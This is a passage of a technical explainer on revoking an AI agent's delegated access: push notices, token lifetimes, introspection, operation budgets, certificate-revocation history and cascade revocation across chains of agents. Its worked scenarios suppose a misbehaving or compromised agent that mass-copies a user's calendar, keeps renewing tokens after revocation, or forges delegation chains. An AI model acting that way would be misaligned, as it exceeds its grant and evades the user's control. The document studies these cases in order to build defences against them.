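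The issuer can resend events that the service hasn't acknowledged, but it may limit the number of attempts. It may also discard events if the service goes too long without polling or the queue takes up too much space. If a service limits how many events it accepts at once, the issuer chooses which to send first, and it makes sense to send revocations before less urgent events.

### Restarts and new servers

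A service can't rely on receiving an event again by either method once it has acknowledged it. If the booking service kept its deny list only in memory, restarting at noon on Wednesday would erase the list and let Ana's agent back in. The service should save each event to permanent storage before acknowledging it, and load the deny list before accepting requests.

A newly added server should start collecting new revocation notices, then copy the existing deny list, and only then accept requests. If it copied the list first, it could miss a notice that arrived after the copy but before it began listening.

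The booking service can pause its stream during maintenance. While the stream is paused, the issuer should hold events for later but may drop some. If the stream is disabled, the issuer holds no events. The framework gives the service no way to request past events, so after an interruption the service needs another way to find the revocations it missed, such as a status list or introspection. With ten-minute tokens, it needs these extra checks for only ten minutes after the stream resumes, because by then every token revoked during the gap has expired.

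### Continuous access evaluation in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID is the login and access service behind Microsoft 365. Its continuous access evaluation, which is based on CAEP, has been generally available since January 2022. Entra sends events to services such as Exchange Online, which handles email, and SharePoint Online, which stores documents. Microsoft lists five events that trigger this:

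- someone deletes or disables the user's account
- someone changes or resets the user's password
- someone turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
- Entra's risk detection rates the user as high risk

After such an event, the service rejects the client's unexpired token with a 401 response and an instruction to get a new token. Entra then reassesses the user and can require a new login.

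An ordinary Entra access token lasts one hour by default, while a token under continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to reach a service, long enough for an agent like Ana's to make 9,000 calls. If the event never arrived, the agent could make about a million calls before a 28-hour token expired, compared with 36,000 for a one-hour token.

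*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, reports that in tests SharePoint and Teams usually refused revoked tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, through which software reaches data in many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

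Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 supported continuous access evaluation, and seven of those issued the longer-lived tokens. The client also chooses whether to request a covered token, so a thief with a stolen refresh token that isn't tied to a device can request an ordinary access token, which these events do not revoke. Microsoft has extended coverage gradually since 2022, adding Azure DevOps in 2025 and Power Platform in August 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026).

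Support for software identities is narrower still. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers service principals, which represent applications, but only when they are for an organisation's own business applications and call Microsoft Graph. Disabling the service principal, deleting it or rating it high-risk triggers revocation. Managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft looks after, are not supported. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* gives a token lifetime of 24 hours for workload identities.

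The workload page doesn't mention Microsoft's separate identities for AI agents. Microsoft's guidance on agents says "some resources" support continuous access evaluation, but this doesn't guarantee that disabling an agent will cancel its existing tokens. According to Microsoft, disabling an agent identity does prevent it from receiving new ones. Most agents on the platform act with the user's identity, so an event about the user may stop them if both the client and the resource support continuous access evaluation. However, none of the five user events corresponds to Ana withdrawing permission from one agent while leaving her other access unchanged.

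### Services the issuer has never dealt with

ERNW found no public interface for connecting an outside company's resource server to Microsoft's system, so a booking service like Ana's could not subscribe to the events directly. The open specifications remove that technical barrier, but each issuer still has to know which services need its notices, keep a working channel to each, and agree with each on credentials, identifiers and what happens after a revocation.

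If 50 issuers each dealt with 2,000 services, they would need 100,000 streams, each with its own agreement. Backman and colleagues allow one organisation to deliver events issued by another, so a shared relay could reduce this to 2,050 connections, one for each issuer and service. Every participant would then have to trust the relay to deliver revocations promptly and keep them private.

Suppose Ana's agent finds a small hotel in Lisbon that accepts tokens from her issuer. The hotel can download the issuer's public key and check the token's signature without identifying itself to the issuer. When Ana revokes the grant, the issuer may not know that the hotel has seen the token, and it has no stream for notifying the hotel. The hotel could request a stream when the agent first appears, but the issuer would have to decide whether to trust it with information about Ana. Sending the event to every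 hotel in case one needs it would reveal her use of the agent to companies that have no reason to know. South warns more generally that OAuth works well for agents within one trust domain but may fall short when they cross between domains.

The issuer can limit this problem through the token's audience. If every service refuses tokens that don't include its address in `aud`, the agent has to return to the issuer for a token the hotel will accept. If the issuer has no stream with the hotel, it can then refuse the request or issue a token that lasts only a few minutes.

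The agent's calls can also go through a gateway, a server between an agent and its tools that admits or refuses each call. The issuer then needs a stream only with the gateway, and the hotel doesn't have to support revocation notices. The gateway must not give the agent the hotel's token, because an agent with a copy could call the hotel directly after Ana had revoked the grant.

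## Choosing between short expiry and active revocation

Status checks and revocation notices need extra software and agreements between companies. A designer could avoid much of this work by giving Ana's agent tokens that last only a few minutes. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how fast the agent works and how much harm a single call can do.

### Refusing renewal

A short lifetime stops an agent only if the issuer refuses to renew the token. Suppose the agent has five-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts until 18:00 on Friday. Ana revokes the grant at 10:00 on Wednesday, but the issuer's renewal software doesn't check for revoked grants. The agent can then keep renewing its access token and working for another 56 hours, just as it could with a single long-lived token.

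Short expiry therefore still depends on revocation. Ana needs a way to tell the issuer that she has changed her mind, and the issuer needs a record of which grants remain in force. But the resource servers don't need notice of the revocation, because the agent soon runs out of tokens they will accept.

The issuer has to block every way the agent could get a new token. Besides using its refresh token, the agent may be able to exchange some other token for a new one or go through the approval page in Ana's logged-in browser.

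Refresh tokens are more useful for longer tasks, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents' tasks may run for extended periods. The foundation oversees the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, an agent's software can request a refresh token, but the issuer may decline. An MCP proposal warns that a malicious client could claim to support refresh tokens just to obtain long-lived access. If a task should take 20 minutes, the issuer can provide one 20-minute access token and no refresh token.

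Each renewal also lets the issuer check the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that assess an agent's software and surroundings before renewing its credentials, and that can adjust how long the next credential lasts. Before renewing, such an issuer might notice that Ana's agent had gained a new tool and ask her to approve it.

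### Calls after revocation and the load on the issuer

The maximum number of calls a revoked agent can make is its call rate multiplied by the exposure window. The table shows this maximum for Ana's agent at 10 calls a second. The last column shows the load on an issuer with 100,000 such agents, each calling one service at full speed.

| Method | Longest exposure window | Most calls after revocation | Requests to the issuer per second |
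|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 3,600 seconds | 36,000 | 28 |
| 5-minute token | 300 seconds | 3,000 | 333 |
| Introspection, with replies cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 | 3,333 |
| Introspection on every call | Almost none | Only calls already in progress | 1,000,000 |
| Push notice that arrives within 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 20 | Depends on the number of revocations |

For the two token lifetimes and cached introspection, the product of the last two columns is about a million, the total number of calls the agents make per second. Halving the exposure window therefore doubles the issuer's load, whether the agent requests a new token or the service checks the token's status.

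Push notices avoid this trade-off because the issuer sends them only when it revokes something. If it revokes 1,000 grants an hour and notifies 50 services each time, it sends about 14 notices a second. Status lists avoid it too, because one download covers every token on the list. If 2,000 services each download one list every five minutes, they make about seven requests a second in total, regardless of how many agents there are.

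A million queries a second would be a very heavy load. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates to websites, used to run a service that told browsers whether a certificate was still valid. Aas (2025) reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the service peaked at about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Caching servers handled most of these, leaving 15,000 a second for Let's Encrypt's own machines. Caching helps less when an issuer wants a fresh answer for every call.

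Demand on a status server can also rise suddenly. Mozilla's *IdenTrust* (2020), an incident record about another certificate company, describes a server that normally received 10,000 requests a second and then faced a peak of 650,000. The report that prompted the record described an outage of several days.

The call counts in the table are maximums. If Ana revokes at a random moment, an access token has on average half its life left, so a 60-minute token would allow about 18,000 calls at full speed. The push figure holds only if the notice arrives. Suppose one notice in 100 gets lost and the issuer never resends it. The average then rises from 20 calls to about 200 with 60-minute tokens, but only to about 35 with five-minute tokens. Short expiry is therefore useful even to an issuer that relies on push, because it limits the damage when delivery fails.

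Very short token lifetimes reduce exposure less than expected if services allow leeway for inaccurate clocks. With two minutes' leeway, a five-minute token works for up to seven minutes and a one-minute token for up to three. Cutting the lifetime from five minutes to one would therefore shrink the exposure window by only 57%, while the issuer would have five times as many renewals to handle.

### Combining a status check with a short token

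If a service uses both expiry and a status check, the exposure window ends with whichever stops the agent first. Suppose Ana revokes when the access token has 40 seconds left, and the booking service is due to download the next status list in 200 seconds. The token expires before the list arrives, so the window lasts 40 seconds and the list doesn't shorten it.

The status list in the earlier example had a maximum delay of about six minutes. It cuts the longest exposure window of a 60-minute token by 90%. It doesn't improve the worst case for a five-minute token, although it may stop some tokens a little early. A service that already uses five-minute tokens should add a status check only if the check's maximum delay is much shorter than five minutes. The service can ask the issuer directly for payments and may not need a check for calendar reads.

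### Slow detection

These figures start from the moment Ana decides to revoke, but the agent may have been misbehaving for much longer. If it began copying her calendar at 08:00 and she noticed at 10:00, it could already have made 72,000 calls. A 60-minute token would then allow up to 36,000 more, while a two-second push notice would allow up to 20 more.

In this example, noticing the problem after ten minutes instead of two hours would prevent 66,000 calls, while replacing the 60-minute token with push notices would prevent at most 35,980. The delay was longer in the Salesloft Drift theft, where the mass revocation came 12 days after the first known data theft. A team with a limited budget may benefit more from alerts for unusual activity than from cutting a five-minute exposure window to two seconds.

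Once detection is automatic, the priority shifts to active revocation, because a fast monitor is worth much less without a fast way to act on its alerts. If a monitor recognises the copying within ten seconds, the agent has made only 100 calls, but a five-minute token could allow 3,000 more unless it is revoked.

### Operation budgets

A token's lifetime limits how long a revoked agent can keep acting, but the number of calls it can make in that time depends on its speed. South proposes limiting the number of operations because time-based expiry is poorly suited to fast agents. The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves open how large the limit should be and who should keep count.

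*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) develops the idea and tests it in a simulation. The paper compares a token to a processor's cached copy of data, which can go out of date when the original changes. Under an operation budget, the agent must return to the issuer after a fixed number of operations. If the issuer has revoked the grant, it refuses a new budget.

The main simulation has one agent that performs 100 operations per "tick", an abstract unit of time. The issuer revokes its credential at the start, and the simulation counts the operations the agent still manages to perform:

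| Method | Setting | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease, meaning a fixed lifetime | 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Periodic check on use | Every 23 ticks, plus one tick of delay | 100 × 24 | 2,400 |
| Eager invalidation, in which the issuer sends out the revocation at once | 5 ticks of network delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Operation budget | 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

Parakhin's main result is that the budget allowed 120 times fewer unauthorised operations than the lease, but that ratio follows entirely from the settings. A lease of half a tick would also have allowed 50 operations, and a budget of 6,000 would have done no better than the 60-tick lease. All ten runs matched the formulas exactly, which shows that the program follows them but provides little evidence about real systems. The check-on-use calculation also uses one tick of network delay, although the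 scenario specifies five. Using five would raise the limit to 2,800.

At 100 operations per tick, the half-tick lease would also need no more renewals than the 50-operation budget, since both would run out twice per tick. Parakhin puts the overhead of this budget at one renewal for every 50 operations, or 2%. For 100,000 agents that each make 10 calls a second, that would mean 20,000 renewals a second, compared with 333 for five-minute tokens.

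The budget's main advantage over the lease is that its limit stays the same when the agent speeds up. At 1,000 operations per tick, the half-tick lease allows 500 unauthorised operations, while the budget still allows only 50. This matters because a thief can use a stolen token much faster than its owner did, and an issuer may not know an agent's top speed in advance.

A call budget is less helpful with a slow agent. At one call an hour, a 50-call budget lasts more than two days, so the token also needs an expiry time. Alternatively, the service can limit the call rate. If it allows no more than 10 calls a second and the token lasts five minutes, the agent can make at most 3,000 calls after revocation.

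Parakhin's other two scenarios don't show a consistent advantage for budgets:

| Scenario | Eager invalidation | Periodic check | Lease | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, with ten agents and authority passed down three levels | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Sudden burst of activity, with five agents | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

These are average numbers of unauthorised operations over ten runs. In the banking scenario, the budget allowed slightly more than the lease, probably because the 120-tick lease had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came at tick 100. In the burst scenario, the lease allowed 184 times as many as the budget, but it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so it could never have stopped an agent. Periodic checks allowed fewer than the budget in that scenario.

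### Keeping count

In Parakhin's published algorithm, the agent keeps its own count and requests a new credential when the count reaches zero. A thief's software could skip that step, so in a real system a resource server or gateway has to keep count and refuse the agent once it has used up the budget.

Counting calls is simple for one server, but if Ana's two services counted separately, a 50-call budget would allow up to 100 calls, as with the read limits during an outage. A shared counter would enforce the limit, but both services would have to update it on every call, which would bring back much of the traffic the budget was meant to avoid. The issuer could instead give each service its own token, with 40 calls for the calendar and 10 for bookings. A company that already sends all of an agent's calls through a single gateway can count them there.

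A large service that spreads requests over many machines has the same problem. If 20 machines each allow 50 calls, the agent can make 1,000.

An agent might also save up budgets by requesting several tokens before anyone revokes its grant. To prevent this, the issuer should withhold a new budget until the service confirms that the agent has used up the old one, or until the old token expires.

Parakhin acknowledges that a budget limits how many operations an agent can perform but not the harm they do. An attacker with 50 calls would choose the most damaging 50. Reading one calendar entry and exporting the whole calendar might each count as one call, so a budget that counts entries would be better. For payments, Ana's 500-euro limit is already a more suitable budget, and it holds however fast the agent spends, provided the booking service keeps an accurate total.

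Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about 10 operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. The simulations don't establish this threshold, since they measure speed in ticks, which could represent any length of time. A fast agent that reads public train timetables can safely use a five-minute token, while a slow one that makes bank transfers may need a check before each one.

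### What happened with website certificates

Browser makers and certificate companies have faced a similar choice between expiry and revocation. A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a site. Someone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless browsers are notified that the issuing company has revoked it.

Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, published *Revocation doesn't work* on his blog, ImperialViolet, in 2011, when certificates typically lasted a year or two. The post describes two ways for a browser to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The browser could download a list of revoked serial numbers, called a certificate revocation list, or ask about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The revocation list is similar to the status list,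 and OCSP is similar to introspection.

The main weakness of OCSP checks was that, according to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, all browsers by default accepted a certificate when they got no answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls this "soft fail", as opposed to "hard fail", in which the browser treats the certificate as invalid. Under soft fail, an attacker who controlled a victim's connection could present a revoked certificate and block the check that would have exposed it. ImperialViolet (2012) compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow. A successful one took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

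In 2014, a serious software flaw called Heartbleed led many websites to revoke certificates as a precaution. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) argued that turning on revocation checks in their browsers would not make readers more secure.

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because Let's Encrypt could see from each query which site someone at a particular network address was visiting. The service also took considerable resources to run. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists, but in January 2026 it also made short-lived certificates, which last 160 hours (just over six days), available to all its customers. Let's Encrypt (2025) had announced that these would contain no addresses for checking revocation. Industry rules permit this, as a contributor to the forum discussion *6 day certificates!?*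 pointed out.

Six-day certificates are still optional. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, which Let's Encrypt updated in July 2026, says the vast majority of its certificates last 90 days. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029.

Shorter lifetimes also leave less time to recover from a failed renewal. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, estimates that a site checking its certificate daily has about 30 chances to renew a 90-day certificate before it expires, but only about three with a six-day one. Similarly, if an agent renews a five-minute token after four minutes, a two-minute fault at the issuer can stop its work. With a 60-minute token renewed after 30 minutes, the agent would keep working through the same fault.

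Revocation can work. Firefox 142 introduced CRLite, a system that stores information about all revoked certificates on the user's computer. Mozilla puts the updates at about 300 KB a day. Because the check is local, it doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting, and an attacker can't defeat it by blocking a live query. A resource server that downloads status lists in advance gets much the same protection until its copy becomes too old.

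### Where the comparison with agents fails

Six days is short for a certificate but very long for an agent. In 160 hours, Ana's agent could make 5.76 million calls.

Renewal also differs between website certificates and agent tokens. Someone who steals a website's private key normally can't renew the certificate, because the certificate company checks that the applicant controls the website's name or address. Expiry therefore shuts the thief out even if nobody notices the theft. Ana's agent can renew its token with its own refresh token, and so can a thief who has stolen the refresh token. Expiry shuts them out only after someone tells the issuer to refuse renewal.

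Other differences favour active revocation for agents. A certificate company doesn't know which browsers will encounter a certificate, but Ana's token lists the two services that may accept it, so her issuer can arrange to notify both. The services also have more reason than a browser does to refuse what they can't check. A browser that blocked websites whenever a status server failed would soon annoy its users, but a booking service that refuses an unchecked payment may avoid a dispute with Ana.

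Finally, an attacker who impersonates a website often controls the victim's internet connection. Ana's agent normally does not control the connection between the booking service and her issuer, so blocking a status check would require a separate attack.

### Advice in current specifications

The specifications for agents recommend short token lifetimes without giving a number. The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says issuers should keep access tokens short-lived to reduce the harm from leaks. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as phone apps, issuers must also replace the refresh token at each renewal. An engineer who worked on MCP's refresh-token guidance at Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools, mentions 15 minutes as a possible access token lifetime. At top speed, Ana's agent could make 9,000 calls in that time.

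MCP offers much less support for active revocation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject invalid or expired tokens with a 401 response, but its list of underlying standards includes neither the OAuth revocation standard nor introspection. Authorization itself is optional in MCP. A product that "supports MCP" therefore may not be able to stop an agent before its access token expires, so a buyer should ask for this separately.

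The draft by Kasselman and colleagues calls short-lived credentials an alternative to explicit revocation, but it also has rules for revocation notices, which any participant may subscribe to. A recipient that learns of a revocation must enforce it "without undue delay" and stop using any cached tokens or decisions that are no longer valid. The draft doesn't define "undue", so two companies that follow it could disagree about whether a ten-minute delay was acceptable.

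The credentials it describes as an alternative to revocation are mainly those an agent uses to prove its own identity. Refusing to renew them can stop the agent from getting new access tokens, but an access token it already holds may keep working until it expires. A designer therefore has to set both lifetimes. If the identity credential lasts five minutes and the access token eight hours, the agent may be able to continue for eight hours.

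For especially sensitive access, Kasselman and colleagues let the issuer require the user's explicit confirmation, for example through a phone notification. Confirmation only in the agent's own interface isn't enough, because the issuer has to make the final decision. Requiring confirmation could reduce the need for revocation, since an agent that needs approval for each large payment has little lasting authority to withdraw.

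Kasselman and colleagues' draft is still unfinished. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted it, and since September 2026 the work has continued as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. The earlier version is no longer active, so implementers should follow the new one.

### A decision table

A designer can calculate the longest acceptable exposure window from the number of calls that would be tolerable after revocation. If Ana could accept 600 more calendar reads at 10 reads a second, the window should be no longer than 60 seconds. The table gives reasonable starting points, though a real system may need different boundaries between "low" and "high". In every case, the issuer must also refuse to renew the token once someone has revoked the grant.

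| Harm from one call | Call rate | Service's connection to the issuer | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One a minute or less | Any | 60-minute token, which allows at most 60 further calls |
| Low | Several a second | Reliable | 5-minute token and push notices |
| Low | Several a second | Unreliable or absent | 5-minute token and a limit on calls, which the service counts |
| High | A few a day | Reliable | Introspection before every call, with refusal if the issuer doesn't answer |
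| High | Several a second | Reliable | Push notices to a gateway that handles every call, 1-minute tokens, and a limit on money or records |
| High | Any | Unreliable or absent | A single-use token for each action, issued after the user confirms it, or no delegation |

Ana's two permissions belong in different rows, so the issuer should give the agent a separate token for each. One read of her calendar does little harm, but the agent can make 10 a second, so the calendar service should accept five-minute tokens and subscribe to push notices. It can also limit the agent to 1,000 reads in any five-minute period, counted by grant so that a new token doesn't reset the limit. It should treat a bulk export as a high-harm action and check with the issuer first.

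The booking service should keep using introspection before each payment. Six bookings would require only six queries, and these would close almost the whole exposure window. The 500-euro limit still applies, and for larger payments the issuer could ask Ana to confirm on her phone.

If Ana revokes both permissions at 10:00:00, the calendar service should refuse the agent by 10:00:02. If the notice gets lost, the agent can make at most 1,000 more reads before its token expires, which happens by 10:05:00 if the service allows no leeway. The booking service will refuse any payment it checks after 10:00:00, but a payment it checked just before then may still go through.

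## Revoking authority that has been passed to other agents

So far, Ana's booking agent has made every call itself, but it could also delegate work to other agents. Suppose it delegates to a flight agent run by another company and lets that agent spend up to 300 of Ana's 500 euros. The flight agent then delegates paying the airline to a payment agent. Ana approved only the booking agent and may not know about the other two, but when she revokes the grant on Wednesday at 10:00, she would expect all three to stop.

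An agent that passes authority to another agent is its parent, and all the agents below a parent are its descendants. Cascade revocation means cancelling a grant together with every grant derived from it. The method depends on how the agents passed the authority on.

### Exchanging tokens at the issuer

In token exchange, which comes from the same standard as the `act` field, the booking agent sends its token to the issuer and asks for a narrower one for the flight agent. The flight agent does the same for the payment agent, whose token might then contain:

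```jsonc
{
  "sub": "user-ana-31",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-3d",             // the agent making the call
    "act": {
      "sub": "flight-b1",            // hired the payment agent
      "act": { "sub": "agent-7c2" }  // Ana's booking agent
    }
  },
  "scope": "bookings:pay:total_eur_300"
}
```

This token names the whole chain but doesn't depend on the tokens above it. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. They accept that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but leave it to each deployment. An issuer that follows the standard could therefore cancel only the booking agent's token, with this result:

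| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The booking agent obtains a 60-minute token for the flight agent |
| 09:55 | The flight agent obtains a 60-minute token for the payment agent |
| 10:00 | Ana revokes the grant, and the issuer cancels the booking agent's token |
| 10:49 | The flight agent exchanges its token for new 60-minute tokens for itself and the payment agent |
| 11:49 | Both new tokens expire, unless the agents have exchanged them again |

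If the issuer checks only the token an agent presents, the two agents could continue like this indefinitely. A refresh token would make this even easier. Jones and colleagues expect that most exchanges won't produce a refresh token, but they allow one when a client needs access after the original credential has stopped working.

The deny list from the earlier example would miss both agents. Its entry matches tokens whose `act.sub` is `agent-7c2`, and in the payment agent's token that identifier is two levels deeper. A service could search the inner levels, but *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) points out that the standard treats them as "informational only".

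The issuer can prevent all of this because it sees every exchange. It should:

1. Record which grant each new token came from.
2. Check every grant in the chain, back to Ana's, before it exchanges or renews a token.
3. Copy the identifier of Ana's grant, `grant-58`, into every derived token, so that one deny-list entry for that grant covers them all.
4. Never let a derived token outlast the token it came from.

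### Narrowing tokens offline

Token exchange requires a request to the issuer each time one agent delegates to another. The token formats Macaroons and Biscuit avoid this by letting an agent add restrictions to its own token offline and pass it to the next agent. South presents token exchange as the choice for centrally managed systems, where it simplifies revocation but adds delay, and the offline formats for more decentralised ones.

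A Macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a piece of text. Ana's chain could use these codes:

```text
code 0 = HMAC(issuer's secret key, token identifier)
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "flights only, up to 300 euros")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "one payment, to this airline")
```

Each agent passes on the list of restrictions and the newest code. The payment agent can't remove a restriction, because it can't work backwards from code 2 to code 1. To check the token, a service needs the issuer's secret key or has to ask someone who holds it. The check recomputes every code, starting with the first, and the service can refuse the token if any of them is on a list of revoked codes. Revoking code 1 would stop the flight and payment agents but not the booking agent.

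Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so any service that has the issuer's public key can check a token. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks. The issuer signs block 0, which contains Ana's limits. The booking agent adds block 1 with tighter limits for the flight agent, and the flight agent adds block 2. Each block includes a new public key, and whoever adds the next block must sign it with the matching private key. An agent receives only the newest private key, so it can't remove earlier blocks.

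Each block also has its own revocation identifier, which is simply the block's signature. The identifiers accumulate down the chain:

| Token held by | Revocation identifiers in the token |
|---|---|
| Booking agent | Block 0 |
| Flight agent | Blocks 0 and 1 |
| Payment agent | Blocks 0, 1 and 2 |

Revoking block 0 cuts off all three agents, while revoking block 1 cuts off only the flight and payment agents. Biscuit's checking software gives the service all the identifiers in a token, but the service has to compare them with its own list of revoked identifiers.

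If Ana's issuer cancels only the first token, the outcome depends on what the services check:

| Type of token and check | Booking agent | Flight and payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged tokens, each with its own status | Stops | Continue |
| Macaroon or Biscuit, every code or identifier | Stops | Stop |
| Macaroon or Biscuit, only the newest code or identifier | Stops | Continue |
| Macaroon or Biscuit, only signatures and expiry | Continues | Continue |

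In the last case, all three agents could work until Friday at 18:00, because a token narrowed offline never has to go back to the issuer unless someone has added a shorter time limit.

Revoking only the flight agent's access is harder. The issuer never received block 1, so it doesn't have the block's identifier. The booking agent should save the identifier when it creates the block, and report it to the issuer if the flight agent's access needs to be revoked. Even after that identifier is revoked, the booking agent could delegate to the flight agent again by adding a new block with a different identifier.

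### Why revoking offline chains is "largely unsolved"

South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation calls revocation in these architectures "largely unsolved". If a user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation to offline tokens further down the chain, which other agents may already have passed on.

Biscuit solves part of this problem because a service can recognise every descendant token by the identifier of block 0, but services still have to learn that this identifier has been revoked. With offline tokens, the issuer may not know that the payment agent exists, let alone which airline it is about to pay. South points to the Shared Signals Framework and to OpenID Provider Commands, which let a login provider tell a service to end a user's session. Both work only with services the provider already knows.

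If the issuer puts a status-list reference in block 0, every descendant's token carries it too, and an airline that has never dealt with the issuer can download the list and check that one position. Ana can then cancel the entire chain, but not a single branch. Revocation is still subject to the usual delay while services use older copies of the list, which is one reason South also recommends operation budgets.

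### What "revoke" can mean

Ana may not always want to cancel the whole chain. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, separated three choices that a revocation involves. Their classification came from database systems, where users can also pass their permissions to one another, but it fits Ana's agents well:

| Choice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Do the agent's descendants lose authority too? | Ana stops the booking agent while the flight agent is halfway through a purchase |
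| Dominance | Does the agent also lose authority that it received from others? | Ana's conference agent has hired the same flight agent |
| Resilience | Does the revocation prevent later grants? | The booking agent hires the flight agent again a minute later |

If each question has two possible answers, "revoke" has eight meanings. The standard OAuth revocation request can't express any of these choices.

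The right answers depend on why Ana is revoking. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, a later paper on the same classification, argues that when someone has abused their rights and lost the revoker's trust, it makes sense to also delete the permissions they issued. If an attacker has taken over the booking agent, Ana should therefore cancel the authority of every agent below it and block new grants to it. If she is only moving to a newer booking agent, she might let the flight agent finish its purchase.

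### Three proposals for cascade revocation

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 add cascading revocation in different ways. All are individual submissions with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and two have expired.

Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, cancel by agent. To stop Ana's booking agent and everything below it, an operator would send this to the issuer's `/agent/revoke` address:

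```json
{
  "agent_id": "agent-7c2",
  "reason": {
    "code": "SECURITY_INCIDENT",
    "description": "Repeated failed bookings"
  },
  "cascade_depth": -1
}
```

A depth of -1 means no limit, and 0 means this agent only. The request can also suspend an agent for a set number of seconds or remove particular permissions. The reply is much more detailed than the bare 200 response of the 2013 standard. In the sample reply, the server revokes one agent directly and three by cascade, cancels 15 tokens, and lists each affected agent and any failures.

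Chen and Su don't explain how the server finds an agent's descendants, and their section on security contains only "TBD". The request also has no field for the user, so revoking an agent identifier that many customers share could stop the agent for all of them. The sample error uses the same code for an unknown agent and one already revoked, so an operator who loses the first reply and retries can't tell whether the agent has stopped or the identifier was wrong.

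Kumar's draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force lists as `draft-mishra-oauth-agent-grants`, revokes authority by grant. Each derived token has a `parentGrnt` field that identifies its parent grant, and it also records its distance from the original grant. When someone deletes a grant, the issuer must revoke all the descendant grants atomically, meaning all or none. Kumar recommends doing this in a single database transaction, so that the payment agent never keeps its authority after the booking agent has lost its own.

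That guarantee applies to the issuer's records. Services may cache a token's revocation status for up to five minutes, and they have to check it only for high-stakes operations such as payments. Reading a calendar isn't one of these, and Kumar suggests token lifetimes of up to eight hours for standard tasks. A descendant that reads Ana's calendar 10 times a second could therefore make up to 288,000 calls after the cascade.

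The `parentGrnt` field names only the immediate parent. The payment agent's token would name the flight agent's grant but not Ana's, so a service notified only about `grant-58` could not match that notice to the token. The issuer has to send a notice for every descendant grant.

Kumar's rules don't allow Ana's chain. The issuer must reject a request to hire an agent that belongs to a different developer, and another company runs the flight agent.

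Sweeney's design revokes authority by token. Each time an agent passes on authority, a central delegation server signs a receipt that links the parent token's `jti` to the child's and names both agents. After a revocation request, the server must invalidate the token within one second and its descendants within five, and report how many tokens it revoked. An agent making 10 calls a second could therefore make at most 50 more calls with a descendant token.

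The five-second limit is realistic because the delegation server is also a gateway that stores the credentials for outside services and makes the calls itself. Sweeney also plans for services that accept tokens directly from agents. Those services would need another way to receive notice of a revocation.

The signed receipts guard against false delegation chains. Sweeney describes a weakness in token exchange, disclosed in February 2026, that lets a compromised agent combine tokens from two unrelated delegations. The issuer then signs a token describing a chain that never existed. A cascading revocation that relied on this token could miss the real descendants or stop somebody else's agents.

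Using `jti` to start the cascade could leave some tokens active when tokens last only 15 minutes, as Sweeney recommends. If the booking agent replaces its token at 09:58, the flight agent's token may still descend from the old one, so a request at 10:00 to revoke the newest token could miss it. Every token also contains a `consent_id`, which identifies Ana's original approval and would be a better identifier for revoking all the tokens.

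| Draft | What it cancels | How the server finds descendants | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Su | An agent | Not specified | April version expired on 29 October |
| Kumar | A grant | Each grant records its parent | March version expired on 3 September |
| Sweeney | A token | Signed receipts link parent and child | Current until 29 January 2027 |

Kumar's design is the most useful model for Ana's issuer because it revokes authority by grant. The issuer would have to allow agents from other companies and put every ancestor's grant identifier in the token, as Biscuit does with its blocks. The issuer could also use Chen and Su's detailed reply and Sweeney's time limits.

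### Limits on the length of a chain

Kumar recommends a default limit of three hand-offs and sets a maximum of ten, while Sweeney recommends a maximum of five. Long chains are hard to cancel because the number of agents grows quickly with each level of hand-offs. If every agent delegates to five others, five levels add 3,905 agents.

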